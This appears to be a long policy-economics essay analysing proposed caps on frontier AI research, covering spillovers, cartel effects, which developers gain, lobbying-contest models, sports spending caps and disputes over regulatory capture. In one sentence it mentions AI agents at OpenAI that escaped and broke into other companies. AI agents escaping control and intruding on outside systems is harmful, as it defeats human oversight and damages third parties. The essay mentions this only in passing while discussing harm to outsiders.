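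They probably overstate the spillover, because a company that is four months behind may have got there mostly through its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how countries might restrain AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag from the catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stand still and remain ahead. If the follower relies largely on the leader's ideas, it slows down when the leader stops, so the catch-up time is much longer than the lag. Epoch AI's four months is a calendar lag, which is consistent with either a high or a low spillover.

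Open-weight developers are also a poor stand-in for the four companies in the agreement. Frontier developers compete for the same few thousand researchers, so ideas may spread faster among them. But they sell access to their models without publishing the parameters, and they have a strong incentive to keep their best methods secret.

Lifland and colleagues say one advantage of slowing American developers is that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. Whatever the size of this spillover, it would also slow improvement in products the agreement doesn't cover, affecting those companies' customers and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

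### Harm to people outside the market

The totals in the first table include only buyers and sellers. Advocates of pacing are worried about harm to people outside these transactions, such as the companies that OpenAI's escaped agents broke into in July. A catastrophe would also harm people who have never used a chatbot.

Suppose each unit of research imposes a harm of h on outsiders. The cap at 5 reduces the two firms' combined research from 25 to 10, so it spares outsiders a harm of 15h. It also reduces the combined surplus of buyers and sellers by 200. The cap therefore raises total welfare if h is more than 200/15, or about 13.3. If h is 20, for example, outsiders gain 300 and total welfare rises by 100, although customers still lose 363.

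The price cartel in the table brings no such benefit, because it leaves research at 12.5. It would help outsiders only if the harm came from use of the product, since the cartel sells fewer units. Some of the harm from AI comes from use, as when criminals get help from a model. A research cap does little about that harm, and could make it worse if the company used the chips freed from research to serve more people.

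Whether a cap helps also depends on its size. In this example, if there are no spillovers and firms choose their own output, free competition produces the best amount of research for buyers and sellers together. Outside harm lowers the best amount to about 12.5 − 0.28h. A cap at 5 is right when h is about 27. When h is 13.3, a cap at 5 is no better than no cap, and a cap at 8.75 would be better than either. Firms that set the cap for profit choose 5.9 whatever the value of h. An agreed cap that stays the same when the evidence about danger changes would therefore look more like the choice of a cartel than of a safety body.

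The calculation assumes that harm rises in step with research, which is almost certainly too simple for AI. If most of the danger comes from a few very capable systems, a cap that delays them by a year spares outsiders much harm only if somebody uses the year well. A cap also has to slow research to do any good, and Barnett finds that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that is right, customers would lose less from a compute cap than the model suggests, but outsiders would also gain less.

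Customers and outsiders overlap, so a subscriber who pays slightly more for a slightly worse AI model may still welcome the lower risk. The economic model leaves this out because it counts only what people gain as buyers. According to Steen and Sørgard, most competition authorities also look at consumer welfare rather than total welfare. Whether a court may weigh harm outside the market is a legal question.

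### A race for a fixed prize

In the two-firm model, all research lowers costs, and customers get part of the saving. But companies can also spend money only to get ahead of each other. Steen and Sørgard present a simple model of such spending, originally about advertising, that works equally well for research.

Four firms compete for customers worth 100 in total. Each wins a share equal to its share of total research spending, and the research changes nothing else. If the other three spend S each, a firm that spends s earns

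100 × s / (s + 3S) − s.

Each firm stops increasing its spending, s, when one more unit of spending would bring in only one more unit of revenue. With four identical firms, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. Each wins a quarter of the prize of 100, or 25, and keeps 6.25 after subtracting its spending.

If the firms agree to halve their research spending, to about 9.4 each, each firm still wins 25 but now keeps 15.6. Prices, sales and the product do not change. The agreement multiplies each firm's profit by two and a half and leaves customers no worse off, because the research it prevents would only have moved customers between the firms.

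Something like this may have happened with cigarettes. Steen and Sørgard cite a study by Eckard suggesting that tobacco companies became more profitable after the United States banned their television advertising in 1970. The ban freed them from a fight for market share that no company could quit on its own.

It is hard to say how much of frontier AI research is a race of this kind. When four companies run nearly the same experiments so that each can release its model a few weeks before the others, most of the duplicated work only helps decide which company releases first. But the same budgets also pay for models with new capabilities, which customers would miss. A cap on dollars or chips reduces both kinds of research and lets each company choose which to cut first. A company that wants to keep its customers might well protect the work that gets its model to market soonest.

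### Prices adjusted for quality

In AI, research often makes the product better instead of cheaper. The two-firm model covers this case if each unit of research adds 1 to what every buyer is willing to pay and the unit cost stays at 20. The firms face the same choices as before, so research, output, profit and consumer surplus don't change. Only the list price changes, to 57.5 under free competition and 55 under the cap.

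The cap lowers the list price, but customers still lose the same 363 because they pay 2.5 less for a product that is worth 7.5 less to them. An authority that looked only at list prices would conclude that the cap had helped them. Economists avoid this mistake by using a quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a given amount of usefulness. Here it is the list price minus the extra value, which gives 45 under free competition and 50 under the cap, as in the original version. For AI, one such price is the cost per finished task of a $20 subscription.

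The model also assumes that firms can always make as much as they want to sell, but AI developers need chips to serve each customer. If a chip shortage limited each of the two firms to 30 units, the price would be 60 however low their costs were. A cap that moved enough chips out of research to let each firm sell 35 units would lower the price to 50. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, which would be a much larger shift.

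Lower prices now may come with slower improvement later. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription completes 100 tasks a month this year, and research at full speed doubles that number every year. Each task costs 20 cents in the first year, 10 cents in the second and 5 cents in the third. Under a cap, the extra chips lower the subscription price to $15, but the number of tasks grows by only half each year. Each task then costs 15 cents, 10 cents and 6.7 cents. Compared with no cap, customers pay less per task in the first year, the same in the second and more in the third, though their monthly bill is $5 lower in all three years.

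An average of this kind does not show how customers differ. Someone who uses AI to summarise emails may have had a good enough model for years and would prefer a cheaper subscription to a better model. A laboratory waiting for a model that can design a particular drug does not benefit from a discount on one that can't.

How far spare compute would lower prices also depends on whether a lack of compute is limiting supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that resell leased computing power to AI users and were finding it harder to get enough. In such a market, extra capacity should bring prices down quickly.

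By the end of November there were signs that chips were becoming plentiful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the chip rental market, reports that Anthropic was handing back capacity and that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. If chips are becoming plentiful anyway, moving more of them out of research will benefit customers less.

The rules could push companies towards the better outcome. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that pacing should begin only when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to shift compute and talent from the dangerous activities to serving customers, building applications or making further research safer. Lifland and colleagues suggest a minimum share of compute for customers, which would force a similar shift. They consider it a weakness of this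 minimum that human researchers could still make models cheaper to run, but customers would benefit because prices could keep falling even while models stopped getting more capable.

### Agreements on price alone or research alone

Economists call it semicollusion when firms collude on one thing and compete on another. Colluding on price has quite different effects from colluding on research.

Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, studied firms that fix prices but still compete in research or production capacity. Such firms do more research than ordinary competitors. In their model, cartel members divide sales so that each firm's profit is the same percentage above what it would have earned by competing. A firm with lower costs would have earned more, so it can claim a larger share, and each firm does extra research to lower its costs and claim more. If research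 is cheap enough, this rivalry leaves the firms with lower profits than if they had also competed on price.

Their formulas can be applied to the numbers used here, which allows a comparison of all four possibilities without spillovers.

| What the firms agree on | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 45.0 | 1,094 | 2,813 |
| Research only | 5.9 | 49.4 | 1,176 | 2,491 |
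| Price only | 14.3 | 62.9 | 1,224 | 1,633 |
| Research and price | 6.7 | 66.7 | 1,333 | 1,422 |

Price fixing alone raises research from 12.5 to 14.3. The extra research lowers costs slightly, but not nearly enough to make up for the higher margin. If research harms outsiders, a cartel that fixes only prices harms them as well as customers.

Firms that agree on research and compete on price don't have this problem. They choose research before output, so there is no later contest in which to waste their gains. They can't lose by choosing research together, as Steen and Sørgard point out, because they could always agree on the amount they would have done anyway. In this example they gain less than price fixers do, and they cost customers about a quarter as much.

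Semicollusion can sometimes leave customers better off. Brod and Shivakumar (1999), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion*, added spillovers and differentiated products to a model of a cartel whose members still compete in research. They found that firms and customers could both be better off than under full competition, or both worse off. When spillovers are large, the extra research prompted by the cartel lowers every firm's costs. Zhao later qualified this result in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion Revisited*. Steen and Sørgard describe simulations by Fershtman and Pakes in which firms that collude on price invest more in product quality, and customers gain more from the better products than they lose from the higher prices.

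There is some evidence that price cartels behave this way. According to Steen and Sørgard's summary, Günster and colleagues studied cartels that the European Commission fined between 1983 and 2004 and found that members' research spending rose significantly in the cartel years. Three Norwegian cement producers kept increasing their capacity because they divided the home market according to how much each could produce. They sold the surplus abroad at prices that didn't cover the cost of the plants. By the time they merged in 1968, the cartel was performing so badly that replacing it with a monopoly increased total welfare, though not the welfare of Norwegian buyers.

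Price fixing is therefore an odd comparison for a research cap. A price cartel gives its members more to gain from research and tends to speed it up, while a cap is designed to slow it. There is also much less evidence on caps. In 2009 Steen and Sørgard found almost no empirical studies of companies that agree on research while competing on price, even though theorists had written about such agreements at length and many countries' laws allowed them.

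## Which AI companies gain and which lose

A cap on research spending would affect identical firms equally, but AI developers differ in how much compute they own, how many customers they have and how good their models already are. Depending on its design, a cap can shrink the leader's advantage over its rivals or preserve it.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 30. Each uses 60% of its compute for capabilities research, which is 60 units for the leader and 18 for the follower. The table compares capping each company's research at 20 units with capping it at 20% of the company's compute. The speeds come from Greenblatt's formula, assuming both companies have the same labour.

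| | Leader's research | Follower's research | Leader's research speed, as a multiple of the follower's | Compute left for other uses (leader / follower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 18 | 1.7 | 40 / 12 |
| 20 units each | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 80 / 10 |
| 20% each | 20 | 6 | 1.7 | 80 / 24 |

The absolute cap removes the research gap. The share cap shrinks it from 42 units to 14, but the leader still does more than three times as much research as the follower. The share cap slows both companies to about 61% of their former speed, so the leader keeps its advantage.

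Even the absolute cap isn't enough for the follower to catch up. Suppose the follower starts four months behind, measured in months of the leader's full-speed progress, and neither company learns from the other. After a year, the follower would be nine months behind with no cap, about seven under the share cap, and still four under the absolute cap. To close the gap, it would need to have better ideas than the leader or copy some of the leader's, and a slower leader produces fewer ideas to copy.

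The absolute cap also puts the follower at a disadvantage outside research. To match the leader's 20 units of research compute, the follower must cut the compute it has for everything else from 12 units to 10, while the leader's doubles to 80. The two would then do research equally fast, but the leader would have far more capacity to serve customers.

The AI Futures Project's two compute proposals, the 15% cap and the 70% minimum for customers, are both defined as shares of compute. Lifland and colleagues list absolute limits as an alternative but don't develop them. If adopted as written, either proposal would tend to preserve the current ranking of the developers it covers.

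### Five limits and four kinds of company

| Limit | Leader | Close follower | New entrant | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in dollars | Large cut, softened if it has cheap chips of its own | Small cut or none | Free at first, but can never outspend the leader | Usually below the cap |
| Cap in chip-hours | Large cut, but can still outbid rivals for staff | Small cut or none | Free at first, but can never out-compute the leader | Usually below the cap |
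| Cap as a share of compute | Keeps its proportional advantage | Stays proportionally behind | Severe cut if it has few customers | Severe cut if others run its models |
| Ceiling on one training run | Loses its largest runs, keeps its extra experiments | Can match the leader's largest run | Free until it reaches the ceiling | Free until it reaches the ceiling |
| Waiting period | Waits after each advance | Waits less often if the rule covers only models that advance the frontier | Rarely waits | Rarely waits |

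A cap on the share of compute used for research is hardest on a company that has nothing to sell yet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to do research first and sell products later. A company like that might use 90% of its compute for research. Under a 20% cap, it would have no customers to use the other 80%.

Open-weight developers have a similar problem because their users run the models on their own machines or rent them from hosting companies, so the computing that serves those users doesn't appear in the developer's records. A developer with millions of users could therefore seem to do almost nothing but research. A regulator could correct for this by counting computing at outside hosts, but it would have to collect the figures from companies that the limit doesn't otherwise cover.

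### What a leader keeps when everyone slows down

A company with many customers gains something from a slowdown even if its research lead shrinks. For example, its current model might earn $100 million a month until a rival releases a better one, which takes four months when research runs at full speed. If all research slows to 61% of that speed, the better model takes about six and a half months, and the current one earns roughly $650 million instead of $400 million. A competitor with fewer customers also gets more time with its current model, but earns less from it.

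In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also help frontier developers strategically. It would give them time to reduce what he calls overhangs, which advances in their models have created.

An existing customer base is worth more when customers can't easily leave. The Congressional Research Service notes that some companies offer tools for switching between competing models, although by some accounts switching can take weeks. A business won't spend weeks switching to a model that is slightly better and may be overtaken next month. It might switch for a large improvement, but a cap on research spending makes large improvements rarer.

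If the developers had agreed on a share cap a few years ago, when OpenAI was the clear leader, Anthropic's rise would have been harder. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Karpf describes the company as beating OpenAI "at its own game".

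The leader's current margin depends on the test. Kahn reports results from 70 text games in which AI models had to work out hidden rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all of the easiest games, while several American and Chinese rivals mostly solved 70% to 80% of them. On the hardest games, it solved 20% and the others less than 5%. Lifland and colleagues put China's raw lag in capabilities at four to eight months, and estimates for open-weight models range from about four months on public tests to ten on private ones. Leads this short can disappear within a year when research continues at full speed, so a rule that froze the ranking would be very valuable to whoever was ahead when it took effect.

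Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's decision to slow down. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and delayed training run. Investors may have expected a law that would also hold back competitors, or welcomed a lower risk of accidents, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

### Research as a barrier to entry

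High research spending can keep new companies out even when nobody intends it to. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries the cost of entering is roughly fixed, so a bigger market has room for more firms. In others, customers respond to quality or advertising, and firms spend more on these as the market grows. This raises the cost of being a serious competitor, and the number of firms may hardly change.

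In Sutton's simplest model, customers spend a total of S and each of N identical firms earns S/N² before paying its fixed costs. If customers spend $16 billion and each firm must spend $1 billion to take part, there is room for four firms, because each then earns $1 billion, just enough to cover that cost. If the market grows to $64 billion and the cost stays the same, there is room for eight. But if competition raises each firm's research spending to $4 billion, the larger market still has room for only four.

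Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. He found that large markets could have many small sellers where firms advertised little, but that a few firms dominated industries with heavy advertising, however large the market grew.

Frontier AI looks like the second kind of industry. The Congressional Research Service warns that the cost of training large models may limit the number of companies able to develop them, and calls the market "currently competitive, albeit small". If a cap held each developer's research spending at $1 billion, the $64 billion market could support eight firms, so by this reasoning an absolute cap helps entrants.

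A cap can protect the leader's head start because it limits future spending but lets companies keep what they have already learned. If the leader has spent $30 billion on research and the cap is $5 billion a year, a newcomer needs six years to spend that amount. Without the cap, a newcomer with rich backers could try to do so in two years.

Better algorithms and published methods partly offset the newcomer's disadvantage. Grok 4's training run cost $390 million, by an outside estimate. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3.5 each year, the same result would cost about $110 million a year later. This makes it much easier for a newcomer to reach last year's frontier, but reaching this year's still requires more research, which the cap restricts.

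### Caps in unequal contests

A cap on each competitor's spending can increase their total spending. Che and Gale showed this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) for two lobbyists competing for a government favour, where the one who spends more wins and both lose what they spent. Che and Gale note that the same model, an all-pay auction, also suits research contests.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a leader and 60 to a follower. The follower would never spend more than 60, so the leader can always outspend it. Knowing this, the follower spends nothing 40% of the time, and the leader can often win while spending little. Under a cap, the leader can no longer be sure of outspending the follower, so the follower's chances improve and it competes harder. Che and Gale's formulas give the following averages.

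| Cap on each firm | Total spending | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 28 | 56 | 50% | 22 | 2 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 45 | 25 |

With a cap of 28, both firms spend the full amount and the total rises by a sixth. Che and Gale conclude that limits on each firm's research spending could increase total research and shorten the expected time to an innovation. A pacing agreement with that effect would do the opposite of what its members intended. In this example, total spending rises only if the cap is between 24 and 30. A cap between 30 and 60 changes neither the total nor either firm's odds of winning, and a cap below 24 reduces spending.

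The profit columns matter more for the dispute over who benefits. A moderate cap hurts the leader, but a severe one helps it because the savings on research outweigh the loss of its better odds of winning. In this example, the leader gains from any cap below 10. If winning were worth 90 to the follower, the leader would make a profit of only 10 without a cap, so it would gain from any cap below 40. If winning were worth 50 or less to the follower, no cap would help the leader. A leader therefore has the most to gain from a limit when its rivals are close, as they are for today's leaders.

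A low cap can also bring in competitors. A third firm that values winning at 54 spends nothing without a cap because the other two would outbid it. With a cap of 17, each of the three spends 17, and the total of 51 is again more than the 48 that the other two spend without a cap.

These results assume a single winner, but several AI developers can have customers at once, and research that fails to win the race may still improve a product. The results also depend on how a regulator enforces the cap. In 2005 Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein showed that a cap has no effect if firms can exceed it at a cost that rises smoothly. Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, agree that this holds for fines, because the leader can pay them and still outspend the follower. They show that non-monetary penalties such as prison can restore the original result when one competitor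 has lower costs. A cap on money can also restore it if the stronger competitor relies on money more than the weaker one does, because the cap restricts the stronger one more. A limit on chips might work in the same way if the leader relies more on chips and the follower more on unusually good researchers.

Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, change the model so that the politician already favours one side. A cap then always helps the favoured side, even if the other side values the prize more, and once the cap binds, tightening it always reduces total spending. Customers may also have favourites. If two developers do equal amounts of research and produce similar models, the better-known company probably gets the sale.

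### Compliance costs and exemptions

Every company would have to pay to log every job, hire auditors and argue over what counts as research. A bill of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but about 0.03% of Anthropic's $65 billion. A company with 130 times the revenue would pay more because it has more jobs to check, but probably not 130 times as much.

A rule can cost a leading company even less if it requires what the company already does. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted. Its rivals would still have to pay to set them up.

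Proposed AI rules usually exempt smaller developers. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for mandatory safety testing would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, sorts developers into several tiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a "large" developer would have to follow a safety framework that it writes itself and hire an auditor to certify that it does. Only a "very large" developer would need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

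Thresholds help a small company until it reaches them. A start-up just under $500 million in revenue that expects $20 million in compliance costs may prefer to stay below the threshold, or to sell itself to a company that already pays those costs. Crossing the threshold imposes a much larger sudden change under a share cap than under an audit requirement. An exempt developer that used 90% of its compute for research would have to cut that share to 20% on the day it crossed the threshold, just as it became a serious competitor. An absolute cap avoids this sudden change if it is set well above what companies of that size spend.

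The same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a single company's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days, renewable, under a final one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). When leads last only a few months, a 90-day order against the leader could decide which company leads next.

Companies can also favour one another without any law. Singh, writing in ProMarket, examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive early access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could, and the security firm CrowdStrike was a member while smaller security firms were not. A research cap excludes nobody in this way, but if its members also shared safety tools or gave one another early access to models, they could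 gain a larger advantage over outsiders than any produced by the cap itself.

### Foreign rivals

A developer outside the limit gains under every design, and the size of the cap determines how much. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, though the gap between individual companies is smaller. Suppose that a Chinese company has 1 unit of compute and an American one has 3.5, Parrack's ratio for leading developers, and that each uses 60% of it for research. If a cap limits the American company to using 20% of its compute for research, it has 0.7 units for research, slightly more than the Chinese company's 0.6. The two are level at a cap of about 17%, and at 15% the American company falls behind, with about 0.53. At 5%, it would do research at a little under 60% of its Chinese rival's speed.

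The American company's lead would not disappear at once. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped completely, because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy.

Parrack argues that a slowdown might do the United States little harm. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of them. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models against theft, which could otherwise erase a lead overnight. And American developers could set their research budgets relative to China's, for example at twice the amount, and use the rest of their compute for customers and safety. Unlike a fixed share, this limit would rise whenever the Chinese companies sped up.

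If a Chinese open-weight model overtook those of the capped American companies, anyone could download it, so American customers might see the effect before governments did. The prospect of such competition would limit what the capped companies could charge and give each of them a reason to leave the agreement.

### Cigarettes, football and Formula 1

There are few agreements among competitors to cap research, so the best evidence comes from limits on other spending.

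The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect on 2 January 1971. Total spending on cigarette advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. By 1975 it had reached $491 million, because the companies moved to magazines, billboards and promotions. Eckard (1991) found that industry concentration had been falling before the ban and stopped falling afterwards. New brands became harder to introduce without television. But the ranking of the existing companies still changed. Philip Morris, which had about 17% of the market in 1970, overtook R.J. Reynolds as the largest seller in 1983.

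The move of cigarette advertising off television resembles a cap on one AI research input, such as chips, because companies can still spend on others. The comparison is weaker for customers. Cigarette advertising did little to improve cigarettes, so smokers lost little when it left television, but limits on AI research spending deprive customers of better models.

European football has something closer to a share cap. From the 2011–12 season UEFA, which runs the European club competitions, required clubs to roughly break even, though it let owners cover losses of up to €45 million over the first two seasons. The rule excluded spending on stadiums and youth training. In 2014 UEFA fined Manchester City and Paris Saint-Germain €60 million each, with €40 million of each fine suspended. Both clubs had very wealthy new owners and were trying to catch up quickly with rivals that earned more.

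Europe's top-division clubs went from a combined loss of €1.7 billion in 2011 to a profit of about €600 million in 2017. Rising television income accounts for part of this. Thomas Peeters and Stefan Szymanski had predicted in a 2014 article that UEFA's earlier spending rule would hold down players' pay and raise clubs' profits. UEFA's newer rule limits spending on players, coaches and agents to 70% of a club's income, so a club that earns €800 million may spend €560 million and one that earns €200 million may spend €140 million. As with the 20% cap on compute, the ratio between the larger and smaller budgets stays the same.

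An AI start-up funded by investors is in much the same position as Manchester City in 2010. A spending limit tied to its revenue or its customers would stop it from spending more than it earns, which is how most challengers in technology have grown. The comparison is limited, however, because football clubs compete for a fixed number of trophies, and one of them still wins the league if they all hire slightly worse players.

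Formula 1 is the closest comparison because its teams compete largely through engineering research. In 2021 the sport capped most of each team's spending at $145 million, and by 2023 it had lowered the cap to $135 million before adjustments. The cap excluded drivers' pay, engines and marketing. Press estimates put the richest teams' earlier budgets at around $400 million, so those teams had to cut heavily, while the smallest were hardly affected.

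Formula One also allows less successful teams more aerodynamic testing. From 2022, the champion team received 70% of the standard wind-tunnel allowance and the tenth-placed team received 115%. When auditors found that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 spending cap, the sport's governing body fined it $7 million and cut its testing by a further 10%, to 63% of the standard. Red Bull then won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. In 2024, McLaren, which had finished fourth the year before, won the team championship, and drivers from four teams won races.

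An absolute cap with an extra handicap for the leader eventually brought the followers closer, although the leader's accumulated knowledge helped it stay ahead for a while. New rules for car design in 2022 also played a part, and three or four seasons are too few to separate the effects. Forbes valued the teams at an average of $1.88 billion in 2023, nearly four times its 2019 figure. Existing teams then resisted a new American entrant, partly because they would have to share prize money with it. General Motors' Cadillac team gained entry for 2026, reportedly for a fee of $450 million.

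A spending cap like Formula 1's would be much harder to apply to AI developers. Formula 1 decides who may race, so a foreign team cannot compete outside the cap, and it publishes results every fortnight. Spectators also enjoy a close race between slower cars, while a customer with a hard task wants the best model available.

### Sacks, Amodei and the charge of entrenchment

David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using regulation to protect itself since well before the pacing debate. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), and he blamed it for state laws that he said damage start-ups. Regulatory capture here means a company shaping rules that it can meet easily and its competitors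 can't. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes much the same charge.

The argument resumed in August 2026. According to Kahn, Sacks attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints. He also considers the frontier market a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of an interview. If he is right about the duopoly, any rule that preserves the current ranking protects those two companies.

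Amodei replied in a post on X, reproduced by The Code, that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples were SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, both of which exempt companies below a certain size. Fortune (2026) notes that he conceded AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much compute. He said open-weight releases only partly solve this, since those models need compute too.

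Lawfare points out that start-ups dispute Amodei's account of how well such exemptions protect them. Kahn takes a middle position, noting that large restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules than family restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring about frontier AI than about regulation in general, because frontier AI has closer to five serious competitors.

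Sacks and Amodei are mostly talking about different companies. An exemption at $500 million would help start-ups, but it would not cover Google, OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI, the companies most likely to take Anthropic's customers next year. The design of the limit matters far more to them than the exemption. A share cap would keep them proportionally behind whichever company has the most compute, which may not be Anthropic. An absolute cap would help the ones with less compute.

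Amodei's November proposal, a waiting period, would mainly slow whichever company is in the lead. That counts against the charge of self-interest, as does Anthropic's decision to start waiting before any law required it. Amodei also says the company has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. However, a follower that overtook Anthropic would have to wait too, so the rule would also slow any company about to pull ahead.

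Sacks offered a simpler test the day after Amodei's September essay. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and to let product liability discipline the industry. A leading company that slowed down alone could hardly entrench itself, because every rival would remain free to pass it, but for the same reason it might not slow the industry much.

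## Whether shared research data helps companies align prices

The comparisons so far assume that developers under a research cap still compete for customers. They may compete less if the reports that verify the cap also show each developer how its rivals' businesses are doing.

### What a price cartel needs

Members of a price cartel need to know what they have agreed, notice when someone cheats, and be able to punish the cheater. George Stigler made this argument in 1964, and the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background paper for competition authorities, uses it to judge information exchanges. An exchange is dangerous if it makes any of these three things easier.

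Cheating on a price cartel can be hard to notice, because a company that loses sales can't easily tell whether a rival has offered secret discounts or customers want less. In the two-firm example, each member of the cartel earns 1,270 a year. A member that secretly sells more earns 1,467 a year, a gain of 197, until the other finds out. Then both compete again and earn 1,094 a year each, which is 176 less than in the cartel.

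Suppose there is an even chance in any six months that a new model upsets the market and ends the cartel anyway. Cheating is profitable if the chance of an upset before discovery is more than 176/(197 + 176), or about 47%, so a cheating member has to stay undetected for about five and a half months. If slower research means an even chance of an upset in twelve months instead of six, the member has to stay undetected for about eleven. A research cap could therefore make a price cartel more stable even if the members shared no data.

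A verified cap meets all of Stigler's conditions for coordinating research, because the members have an agreed limit, an auditor checks it, and anyone who feels cheated can go back to full speed. It is less useful for coordinating prices. Developers can't work out what to charge for a subscription from a 15% limit on research compute, although they could settle on one another's published prices without discussing them. The cap does give them an extra way to punish price cuts. In the two-firm example, a cap at 5 is worth 81 a year to each firm, and either could threaten to abandon it if the other cut its prices.

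The OECD considers collusion more likely where there are few sellers, similar products, steady demand and high barriers to entry. Frontier AI has few sellers and high barriers, but the market is not steady, since one company's revenue can grow sevenfold in eight months. A cap on research spending would probably make the market steadier.

### What rivals could learn from a fortnightly report

Competitors could learn something from most of the figures in the fortnightly reports that Larsen and Dean propose.

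| Item in the report | What a rival could work out | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Share serving customers | Whether usage is growing, and rough capacity if it can estimate the company's total compute | Prices, discounts, customers' names, computing per answer |
| Idle share | How much extra demand the company could meet at once | Whether the chips are spares, faulty or waiting for a launch |
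| Capabilities research share | Whether the company is keeping to the cap | What it is researching and when it will finish |
| Ratios for converting chips to a common unit | Which kinds of chip it uses | What it pays for them |
| Descriptions of sampled safety and other projects | Possibly that it is testing an unreleased model | The release date and price |

The share of compute that is idle may matter most for prices. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slowdown, 51% of a company's compute serves customers and 7% is idle, so the company could take on at most 14% more usage before it had to rent chips or move them from other work. A rival that knows this can raise its own prices more safely, even without a cartel, because the company has little room for the customers the rival would lose.

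The report would be a crude way to catch a company cheating on prices. If a general price cut brought in 10% more usage, the customer share would rise from 51% to about 56% and the idle share would fall to about 2%. A secret discount for a business that accounts for 1% of usage would move the figures by half a percentage point at most. That is far less than the likely auditing error of about 6%, though the same error in every report would not hide changes. Usage also rises without a price cut when customers give AI agents longer tasks or a new model needs more computing for each answer.

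Companies would also learn little about coming releases from the research share. A large training run might make the share jump if there were no cap, but a binding cap keeps it near 15% every fortnight. A growing stock of idle chips might then be a better clue that a launch is near.

A limit set in chip-hours would reveal more than a limit set as a share of total compute, because a company would have to publish amounts instead of percentages. Rivals would then know its capacity without estimating its total compute.

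### Evidence from concrete and meat

In the 1990s, to encourage competition, the Danish authorities published the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Albæk and colleagues concluded that publishing the prices had probably weakened competition. Denmark later stopped publishing them.

More recent evidence comes from Agri Stats, an American company that collected data from meat processors' accounts, audited it and sent it back to them in detailed reports. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) cites estimates that, after allowing for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when the reports stopped. Bacon prices had risen by over 20% when Agri Stats began to cover bacon, and fell by about 8.6% when it stopped. These estimates came from the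 plaintiffs' expert and were not tested at trial because the parties settled.

Both cases involved prices, which a compute report leaves out. But the Justice Department also objected to the sharing of output data, because a company that knows its rivals' output can better predict their prices. The department also considers a trusted auditor a risk, because competitors rely more on audited figures. Auditing a research report for safety purposes would therefore make it more useful to a cartel.

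### Whether research partners stop competing on price

Companies that cooperate on research might compete less on price even without such reports. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) looked for this effect in 785 research joint ventures that companies registered between 1985 and 1999 under an American law offering them milder antitrust treatment.

The study used market shares because good data on prices and costs are scarce. If a venture lowers its members' costs, the members sell more and take customers from outsiders. If the members use the venture to collude, they hold back sales and outsiders gain. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests collusion.

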